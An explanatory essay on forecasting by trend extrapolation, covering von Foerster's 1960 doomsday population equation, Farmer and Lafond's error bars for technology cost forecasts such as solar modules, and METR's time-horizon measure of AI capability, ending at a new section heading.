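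The mathematics follows in a few lines. Let *N* be the population and *a* its growth rate, so that the number of people added per year is *aN*. If *a* is constant, the population grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. The authors instead assumed that *a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*), where *a*₀ and *k* are constants to be found from the data. The number of people added per year is then *a*₀*N*^(1+1/*k*). If *k* is 1, this is proportional to *N*², so a population twice as large adds four times as many people a year. The solution is a hyperbola:

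*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

Here *t* is the year, *K* is a constant that combines *a*₀ and *k*, and *t*₀ is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and *N* becomes infinite. An exponential curve also grows without limit, but it is finite at every date.

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the constants that came closest to them. These were 2026.87 ± 5.50 for *t*₀, (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ for *K* and 0.990 ± 0.009 for *k*. The fitted equation is therefore:

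*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%, which is small for data that include guesses about the Roman Empire. The fraction 0.87 puts doomsday in mid-November. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), von Foerster chose the exact day, his own 115th birthday, from within the margin of error.

On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time remaining until 2026. (The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its formula yields 0.503.) The population should double from its 1960 level by about 1994, double again by about 2010, and then keep doubling at ever shorter intervals as 2026 approaches.

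"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed that, with its equation and the evidence of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Doomsday had not happened, so the paper was comparing these estimates with its own extrapolation. The comparison shows only that the estimated date settled down as data accumulated. A hindcast would use only the data available at an earlier date and compare the result with what happened. Charlemagne would also have needed a reason to choose this equation.

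They were more careful about the past than about the future. Run backwards, the equation puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. They said that such inconsistencies were to be expected, because the assumption that people communicate loses its meaning far enough back. Norton asks for this kind of reasoning, which limits the curve to the conditions in which its mechanism works.

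### How the population left the curve

The equation gives a population of 2.8 billion for 1960, 6.9 billion for 2000 and 27 billion for 2020. The United Nations, which revises its figures slightly every few years, puts it at about 3.0, 6.1 and 7.8 billion. *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (Keyfitz, 1977), written in September 1976, reports the population passing 4 billion. *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (Cohen, 1992) gives a UN figure of 5.3 billion for 1990. *Population Question Revisited* (Moffett, 1994) puts the population at about 5.6 billion, and *End of the Population Explosion?* (Discover, 1997) puts it at 5.8 billion. *End of the World Prediction* (IBTimes UK) cites a UN estimate of 8.2 billion for 2024.

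| Year | Equation (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1976 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For three decades, the world's population was slightly ahead of the curve. It reached 5 billion in 1987, when the equation gave 4.7 billion. The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby followed the equation for years. His *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the curve was closer to the actual population than many demographic projections were.

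Accounts differ on when the population fell behind the forecast. IBTimes UK says around 1993, while Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The disagreement is small, because the two lines cross at about that time and world population estimates are too imprecise to fix the year.

The problem was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK, three years after the paper came out. On the fitted curve the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left until doomsday, which gives 1.6% for 1963. Real growth was faster, so the population moved ahead of the curve. After that, real growth slowed, while the curve's growth rate rose to 2.1% by 1980 and 2.7% by 1990. Moffett wrote in 1994 that at current rates the population would double by 2035, in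 about 41 years. Under the equation it would double in less than 17. The curve matched the 1994 population almost perfectly even though its growth rate was badly wrong, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed the error.

Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen on von Foerster: "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Cohen adds that nobody knew at the time that growth was about to peak.

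Nobody could have predicted the turning point from the 1960 data alone, but the causes of growth gave reason to doubt that the curve would continue. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains that growth had accelerated mainly because fewer people, especially children, were dying. Once child mortality was low, it had little further to fall. At the early 1960s birth rate of about 35 per 1,000 people a year, the population could not have grown by more than about 3.5% a year even if nobody had died. The equation requires faster growth than that before 2000.

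After that, the population could have stayed on the curve only if people had more children, and biology limits this too. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age. If each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year, and the equation's growth rate passes that before the end of 2022. In practice, birth rates fell. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two children.

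The proposed mechanism may still have been real. Ediev thinks the historical fit could reflect a feedback in which more people produce more knowledge, which improves survival and allows further growth. A forecaster who correctly identifies what drove a trend can therefore still be wrong to extend it if she hasn't asked how much longer that driver can work.

### Projection and forecast in the same paper

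Defenders of von Foerster and colleagues can point out that the paper's subtitle makes the date depend on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years, so the date is a projection. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe people would multiply to infinity and was using the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth. He and his colleagues also proposed preventing that outcome with a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat", which would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, so they did not consider it inevitable.

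Other sentences in the paper drop the condition. Von Foerster and colleagues write that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and conclude "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep people fed for at least three more generations. The second statement is a forecast, and it has been fairly accurate so far. In 1962, after critics had responded, they published "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" in *Science*, with a title that makes the distinction their original article had blurred.

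Calling a calculation a projection rather than a forecast protects its author from one kind of criticism. If population growth slows, the projection is not false, because it only described what would happen if growth didn't slow. But it gives no reason to expect an overcrowded world unless someone also argues that growth is likely to continue. Official demographers often call their work projections, which leaves readers responsible for using the numbers as forecasts. Most readers do so anyway, because they want to plan for things like how many schools to build.

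When the date arrived, about 8.3 billion people were alive. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, marked it with a two-day meeting. Its announcement, *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, said the meeting would discuss the value of attempts like von Foerster's "and the nonsense in them", along with the approaching peak in world population. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*, participants debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it or make matters worse. Some cited warnings that had worked, such as those about acid rain and the ozone layer, which led governments to curb pollution.

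A projection can fail because people heeded it as a warning. Excusing the doomsday equation on these grounds would need evidence that the paper, or the alarm it contributed to, lowered birth rates. The fall has other explanations, including contraception, women's education and lower child mortality, which would have applied even if von Foerster had never published.

The economist Javier Birchenall had made a different criticism in *Science* shortly before the conference. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, he thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a passing demographic change as a timeless law. To parody today's worries about depopulation, he applies Japan's natural decrease of 0.77% a year to the whole planet and says it would be empty on 5 May 3108. (A steady decline of 0.77% would still leave about 2 million people then, so the newspaper presumably left out a step.)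 He gives the same warning about technology and AI, where he says current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

### Three curves through the same points

Von Foerster and his colleagues knew about curves that level off, and rejected them for human beings because of their theory about communication. The data alone would not have decided the matter for the future. An invented example shows why. Suppose that some quantity stands at 100 in year 0 and 150 in year 10. Three common curves pass through both points:

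- An exponential curve grows by the same percentage each year. Here it is 100 × 1.5^(*t*/10).
- A hyperbolic curve grows by a rising percentage and becomes infinite at a fixed date. Here it is 3,000/(30 − *t*), which becomes infinite in year 30.
- A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, then slows as it nears a ceiling. With a ceiling of 500 it is 500/(1 + 4*e*^(−0.0539*t*)).

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
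|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 122 | 120 | 123 |
| 10 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 20 | 225 | 300 | 212 |
| 25 | 276 | 600 | 245 |
| 30 | 338 | infinite | 279 |

In the first ten years the curves never differ by more than about 3%. The population estimates typically differed from their curve by 7%, and if the measurements here were off by that much, nobody could tell from those years which curve is right. By year 25 the highest curve is more than twice the lowest.

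The ceiling is especially hard to estimate from early data. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 can pass through the same two points, and it also gives 123 in year 5. Percentage growth on a logistic curve slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so while that share is small, the ceiling has little effect on the data. Statistical software will still estimate a ceiling from early data, but independent evidence of a limit, such as the number of households that could ever buy the product, is a better guide.

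In 1976 there were all three kinds of forecast for world population. The doomsday equation gave an infinite population in 2026. Keyfitz calculated that the population would reach about 15 billion by 2050 if it kept growing at the same rate, and noted that others thought it had already reached its ceiling at 4 billion. The population has since doubled, and the UN now expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. None of the three forecasts was close, although the data up to 1976 had not clearly ruled any of them out.

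Even someone who is sure that the right curve is a hyperbola has to choose which hyperbola. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the equation, suggests moving doomsday to 2100 and changing *k* from 0.99 to 1.17, which it calls "a reasonably nice fit". That judgment is made by eye and is generous, since the revised curve rises 3.4-fold between 1700 and 1958, while the original rises 4.7-fold. But a reader who saw only the original margin of ±5.5 years might suppose that the data excluded anything like 2100, when that margin is valid only if the curve has the assumed form.

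Better data have also shortened the period that the hyperbola describes. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found slow exponential growth that gradually accelerated and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The hyperbola had seemed to hold for two thousand years, but it held for less than three hundred. Willms added the data since 1960, found that they no longer supported the 1960 equation, and replaced it with curves that have a ceiling and five adjustable constants. These curves can fit a much wider range of histories, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. The reason to expect a ceiling comes instead from what is known about births and deaths.

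### How people choose what to plot

The forecaster's choice of which quantity to track matters as well as her choice of curve. Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about AI and the economy, raised this in one of the comments that Hanson collected in 1998. (The comment is unsigned, but its writer mentions the Hypereconomy project, which was Chislenko's.) He recalled that people first watched the population explosion, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. At each stage they paid most attention to whatever was "just about to peak", and all of history seemed to them like preparation for it. When it slowed down, they forgot it and moved on.

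He called projection without any analysis of mechanisms "just a mental exercise". He had done one with his son, working out when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

The warning has a mathematical basis. A quantity on a logistic curve adds the most per year when it is halfway to its ceiling. If people notice a quantity when its yearly gains are largest, they will tend to notice it at about that point, when it can double at most once more. Chance adds to the effect. Someone who picks, out of a hundred indicators, the one that rose most in the past five years will probably pick one that had unusually good luck, and that luck is unlikely to last.

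Chislenko's pattern does not predict when a given trend will end, as his latest example shows. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in about 2005, but memory and the number of transistors on a chip kept growing for many years after he wrote. Anyone who took the popularity of these trends in 1998 as a sign that they were about to level off would have been wrong. A forecaster who chooses a quantity because it is rising fast, as most people have with the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, should therefore examine the causes of the rise more closely before extending the line.

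### A checklist for projectible trends

A forecaster can ask five questions about a trend before extending it. A trend that does badly on one of them may still continue, so the answers should affect how confident she is and how far ahead she forecasts. She calculates the width of the error bars separately. The first two questions matter most because they concern the facts that would make the extrapolation reasonable.

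1. What drives the trend, and can it keep doing so? "Technology always improves" is too vague to count. "Each new factory wastes less material than the last" is better, because someone can check it and notice when it stops. Population growth had a known driver in 1960, but falling mortality could not continue for long.

2. What limits are known, and how far away are they? The distance should be in the same units as the trend. If a battery pack costs $100 and its raw materials cost $40, there is room for one halving but not for two, unless the materials get cheaper. If she knows of no limit, she should find out whether anybody has looked for one.

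3. Have similar trends persisted? The comparison has to include trends that stopped, which are harder to find because people no longer talk about them. The authors of the doomsday equation knew that populations of flies and bacteria level off. They argued that people were different, which was reasonable, but it left them with a single case and no record of how such cases end.

4. Did somebody choose the quantity before its rise was visible? If not, the data that attracted attention can't also serve as a test, and only later data count. When Gordon Moore made his projection in 1965 he had only a few years of figures, so the decades that followed were a real test of it. The doomsday equation also passed a test of this kind for about thirty years, so success on new data is not enough without a good answer to the first two questions.

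5. Is the extrapolation short beside the record? Von Foerster and his colleagues thought theirs was, since they had almost two thousand years of data and went only 4% beyond it. But a forecaster should count doublings as well as years. On their curve the population had doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958. To follow it as far as 2020 would have taken three more doublings in 62 years, and to reach doomsday would have taken infinitely many.

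## Putting error bars on an extrapolated trend

A forecaster with good reasons to extend a trend still has to say how far off she might be. One way to estimate this is to check how far off similar forecasts have been. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) turns this idea into a formula and tests it on the costs of dozens of technologies.

### Why Farmer and Lafond use a random walk

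The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps, so a cost that falls by 10% every year appears as a straight line. The method assumes that each year's deviation from the line is noise that doesn't carry over to the next year. Suppose the line gives $100 for this year and $90 for next year, but the actual cost this year is $80. The method still forecasts $90 for next year, which would be a rise of an eighth in the middle of a long decline.

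Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, the drift *μ* is the average yearly change in *y*, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. In the example, the model forecasts $72, which is 10% below $80. The shock that brought the price down to $80 stays in the price permanently, and next year's shock is added to it.

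This suits a lot of technological change, because manufacturers that find a cheaper process can keep using it. It suits temporary disturbances less well, such as the silicon shortage that kept solar modules expensive in the mid-2000s. Their price dropped quickly once supply recovered. Most of the cost records were too short to distinguish the two models with standard statistical tests, but the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short spans.

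The error bars depend heavily on whether shocks to the trend disappear or accumulate. If they disappear, someone who knows the slope of the line can forecast twenty years ahead about as accurately as one year ahead. If they accumulate, the error grows with how far ahead the forecast looks, even for someone who knows the average rate of change exactly.

### The error formula

The forecast for log cost is the log of the latest cost plus *τ* times the average yearly change in log cost over the last *m* years, where *τ* is the number of years ahead. The average depends only on the first and last costs in that period. The costs in between matter only for estimating *K*, the yearly volatility.

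Future shocks are one source of error. Each of the next *τ* years brings a shock with variance *K*², and because the shocks are independent, their variances add up to *τK*².

The other source is error in the estimated drift, which is an average of *m* noisy changes and so has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast includes the same error every year, so after *τ* years the error is *τ* times as large and its variance is *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

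The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same *m* changes. Allowing for this multiplies the total by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), where *K* now stands for her estimate:

Expected squared error = *K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Suppose a forecaster has six years of prices, which give five yearly changes, and wants to forecast twenty years ahead. The last bracket is 20 + 80 = 100 and the correction is 2, so her expected squared error is 200*K*². With 33 yearly changes, the bracket would be about 20 + 12 = 32 and the correction about 1.07, so her expected squared error would be about 34*K*². Her typical error is the square root of the expected squared error, so it is about 2.4 times as large with the short record.

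The two terms in the bracket are equal when *τ* = *m*. When a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, error in the estimated rate therefore adds more uncertainty than future surprises do. This quantifies the earlier advice to keep an extrapolation short relative to its record.

### Testing the formula on past forecasts

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They took whatever data they could find, so the list includes transistors, polyester fibre, milk and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

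They then tested the model with hindcasts. For each technology, they took every year with enough earlier data, fitted the model to the previous five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than twenty years ahead. Many of the records covered only 15 or 20 years, so a longer window would have left far fewer forecasts to check. Where the records allowed windows of up to 16 changes, longer windows gave smaller errors, roughly as the theory predicts.

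Errors for different technologies aren't directly comparable. The log cost of milk typically strayed from its drift by about 0.02 a year, while that of DNA sequencing strayed by 0.83. The paper therefore divides each error by the estimated *K* and by the square root of *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. If the formula is right, the scaled errors of a one-year forecast for milk and a fifteen-year forecast for hard drives should follow the same distribution, Student's *t*. It resembles a normal distribution but has fatter tails, because *K* is an estimate.

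The squared errors grew with the span of the forecast much as predicted, but they were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that years of unusually fast progress tend to cluster, as do slow ones, so the shocks cancel out less often. To allow for this, they let a fraction *θ* of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. With *θ* = 0.63, the squared errors agreed with the model within sampling error at every span from one to twenty years, and the rescaled errors fell close to a single distribution.

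That agreement is limited evidence for the model, because the authors chose 0.63 to match the errors. When they measured the carry-over directly in each record, the average was only about 0.25, and a model with that value failed their test of the error distribution. Some of the extra error may therefore come from something other than carry-over, such as real changes in the drift. The ranges can still be about the right width on average, but *θ* may not describe how innovation works.

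A single constant is unlikely to fit thousands of errors by luck. But the number of hindcasts exaggerates the evidence, since many overlap and well over half the technologies are chemicals. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by simulating thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure. They also repeated the analysis on random halves of the technologies, and the errors grew in the same way. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress was somewhat slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to test this.

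The data also showed that faster-improving technologies are more volatile. A straight-line fit gives a *K* of about 0.10 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year, and about 0.40 for one whose log cost falls by 0.50. The paper reports no known prior reason to expect this, but suggests that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. Either way, forecasts for fast-improving technologies need wider error bars than forecasts for slow ones.

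### The solar forecast

The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes in that cost.

For 2025, twelve years ahead, the expected change in log cost is 12 × −0.10 = −1.2. Since *e*^(−1.2) is about 0.30, the median forecast is 0.30 × $0.82, or about $0.25. With *m* = 33, *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 16.4, and autocorrelation raises this to 29.8. Multiplying by *K*² gives a variance of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.82 in log cost. The price should therefore have a 68% chance of being within a factor of about 2.3 of the median, and a 95% chance of being within a factor of about 5.

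| Year | Median (2013 dollars per watt) | 68% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 | 0.19 to 1.28 |
| 2025 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.56 | 0.05 to 1.27 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 0.02 to 1.18 |

The median falls by more than two-thirds between 2018 and 2030, but the top of the 95% range hardly moves, because the growing uncertainty almost cancels the expected decline. A company that would go bankrupt if modules cost more than $1 therefore has little reason to be reassured by the trend.

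Farmer and Lafond estimate a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. In their forecast, the median log cost falls by 1.7 over those seventeen years, with a standard deviation of 1.03, so an unchanged cost would be about 1.65 standard deviations above the median. Without the allowance for autocorrelation, the same calculation gives only 1.3%.

In 2025 Chinese manufacturers were exporting standard modules for roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That is inside the forecast's 95% range for 2025, $0.05 to $1.27, but below its 68% range, and the forecast probability of a price that low was about 7%. The comparison makes the forecast look somewhat worse than it was. The forecast was for an average selling price, and buyers in some countries, including the United States, paid much more because of tariffs. Many Chinese manufacturers were also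 selling below the cost of production during a glut. Because the 95% range was so wide, a single price falling inside it is only weak evidence that the error bars were the right size.

A forecaster can use the same distribution to compare two technologies. Suppose a rival to solar costs a third as much in 2013 and its price never changes. The median solar price falls to the rival's price around 2024. The probability that solar is cheaper is about 10% in 2018, 50% in 2024 and 72% in 2030. A trend line without error bars would show only the 2024 crossing, and a forecaster who relied on it might plan as if that date were certain.

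### Time or experience

Researchers in this field use "Moore's law" for any steady exponential fall in cost over time. The main alternative is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. For solar modules, that percentage is about 23%.

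In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) applied the same method to Wright's law as to Moore's. They modelled the yearly change in log cost as a constant *ω* times the yearly change in the log of cumulative production, plus noise, then derived error bars and ran hindcasts on 51 technologies. Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than Moore's, and when one rule missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

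The two rules agree because cumulative production tends to grow smoothly. One bad year can halve a factory's output but hardly affects the total it has ever made. If the log of cumulative production grows by a steady amount *r* each year, then under Wright's law log cost changes by *ωr* each year, which is Moore's law with *μ* = *ωr*. For solar, *ω* is −0.380 and *r* is 0.318, so *ωr* is −0.121. Lafond and colleagues measured *μ* directly, from a slightly longer record than the 2015 forecast used, and also got −0.121. With data like these, nobody can tell whether time or accumulated experience better explains the fall in cost.

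The difference matters when production stops growing at its old rate. If *r* for solar fell by half, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by about 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict about 12%. A government considering a subsidy needs to know which is right, because only under Wright's law would buying more modules make them cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn that the data don't establish that higher production lowers costs. Cheaper modules also sell better, so falling costs may cause production to rise.

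Wright's law also needs a forecast of production to predict the cost on a particular date. In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues assumed that future production was known, which gave Wright's law information no forecaster at the time would have had. Its small advantage over Moore's law therefore doesn't show that it would better forecast the cost in a given year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had ranked Wright's law first among six rules tested on 62 technologies, but Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie with Moore's law.

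*From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies Wright's law to space launches. In its central scenario, the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit falls from about $3,800 today to $1,600 at the end of this decade and $300 in 2040. This assumes that the payload launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average from 2010 to 2025, so the $300 is only a projection until someone estimates how likely that growth is. The paper uses 2010 as the starting point because a statistical test suggested that costs had begun to fall faster with experience around then. It also tries slower and faster growth, which is sensible because the projection reaches about as far ahead as the chosen period goes back.

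### Models against experts

Most technology forecasts come from expert judgment. Experts can consider a new factory or an unpublished laboratory result that isn't yet in the cost data, and a new technology may have no data to extrapolate. But Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident, with actual values falling outside their ranges too frequently. Their mistakes don't all go in one direction. Farmer and Lafond cite American forecasts that underestimated the cost of nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

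*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked both kinds of forecast against 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The expert forecasts were ranges given in earlier surveys, and the model forecasts were produced from past dates using versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were generally closer to it.

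Even so, nearly all the forecasts were too pessimistic. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the median forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The researchers caution against concluding that models are better in general, because they compared few technologies over no more than ten years, and some of the experts' ranges did contain the result.

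Meng and colleagues think the likely cause of the pessimism was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, the misses had a common cause, and five of them are much weaker evidence against the method than five independent misses would be. A common cause also means that a forecaster who adds up the costs of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, and treats their errors as independent, will get too narrow a range for the total because she will expect the errors to partly cancel out.

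The gap was much larger for the models that inform climate policy. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The actual decline was 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline leaves 77% of the original cost, while a 15% decline leaves 20%. One reason may be that many of these models set minimum costs, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. The modelling teams called their results projections, but governments used the numbers to plan.

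Way and colleagues also ran hindcasts with Wright's law for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For the first three, most of the later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but their ranges were correspondingly wide. As in the 2017 study, these hindcasts used actual later production, not forecasts of it. The climate models' production forecasts were far too low, which caused some of their error about costs. Several people worked on both the method and these tests of it, so checks by other groups are valuable.

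Other researchers have since combined the two approaches. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who in 2024 asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed. They used the record of technologies with similar ratings to estimate how quickly its cost would fall with experience. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, their estimated ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. This is a promising way to use experts, because they judge a design they can inspect, while the estimated rate of improvement comes from data.

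### Where the error bars are too narrow

The sample used to test the formula contains only technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond dropped thirteen technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and Brazilian ethanol, and they applied this filter to the full records. Someone forecasting from the middle of a record wouldn't have known which technologies would pass. A technology whose cost fell for five years and then stalled could be excluded, and the test would then omit the bad forecasts made from its early decline. Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies have roughly constant costs after inflation. A forecaster who notices a promising five-year decline should therefore add some probability that the technology belongs to this larger group.

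The units being priced also change. A television set today does far more than one from 1950, so the price per set understates progress. Power stations have become cleaner and safer, which raises their costs even though the technology hasn't got worse. Farmer and Lafond didn't correct for these changes, and they expect better data to give more accurate forecasts.

Trends sometimes break, as when the cost of building coal plants stopped falling around 1980 and began to rise. The hindcasts include some breaks, so the error bars allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency. But the formula uses only past costs, so it gives the same range to a technology with plenty of room to improve and to one about to reach a physical limit if their past costs look alike. The forecaster has to add what she knows about causes and limits.

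The ranges also depend on the model having the right form. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that the same learning rate can produce materially different cost projections for electrolysers, depending on whether the forecaster assumes that experience in one region or with one design reduces costs in others. Error bars calculated within one model leave out this difference, so a forecaster who can't choose between two reasonable models should widen her range to cover both.

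Even an accurate cost forecast doesn't show what people will do with the technology, or how much of it they will use. Farmer and Lafond also simply extrapolated the growth in solar energy, without error bars, and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of all energy. Module prices have fallen at least as fast as the trend implied, but solar farms also need land, grid connections and a way to supply power at night.

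## Extrapolating the measured progress of AI systems

The price of a solar module is easy to look up, but AI capability has no obvious unit. Test scores don't help a forecaster much, because they stop at 100% and nobody knows how much more capable a system is when its score rises from 60% to 80%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), working with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They found that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

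### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes about 45 minutes. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

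METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. If METR has no successful attempt at a task, someone estimates how long it would take.

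Each AI system attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Systems pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones, so METR fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

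METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6. The fitted curve gives a 70% chance of success on a three-hour task, 40% on a 24-hour task, and 17% on a task that would take a person 167 hours, or one working month. But no task in the collection is longer than 30 hours, so nobody has tested that last figure.

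A 12-hour horizon means that a system is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. The system usually finishes much faster than a person would, and its chance of success varies from task to task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

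### From twelve hours to a working month

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the 50% horizon will reach a working month. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings. In January 2026 METR (2026) published three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the data go. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, they give these dates:

| Data used | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
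|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 746 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 497 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 337 days | January 2027 |

The choice of data window alone moves the date by 13 months. A forecaster can't choose between the windows by goodness of fit, because each doubling time is already the best fit to its own window. A longer record averages out more noise, which favours starting in 2019. But if developers began improving their systems in a new way around 2024, the older data come from a process that has since changed. The 89-day figure also rests on the fewest systems, and METR gave no error bars for it. For the period since 2023, METR gave a range of 107 to 161 days, which alone puts the date anywhere from March to October 2027.

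All three dates are projections, and none of them comes with a probability that the pace will hold.

Later measurements allow a rough check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's results with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Astra came out in early September, seven months after Opus 4.6. By then the horizon should have reached 62 hours at the fastest of the three rates, 37 at the middle one and 25 at the slowest. A working week of about 40 hours is closest to the middle one. The check is rough because METR changed the tasks in between and "about a work week" is imprecise.

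The same report puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in September 2026 to a working month in about April 2027.

### Errors in the starting point

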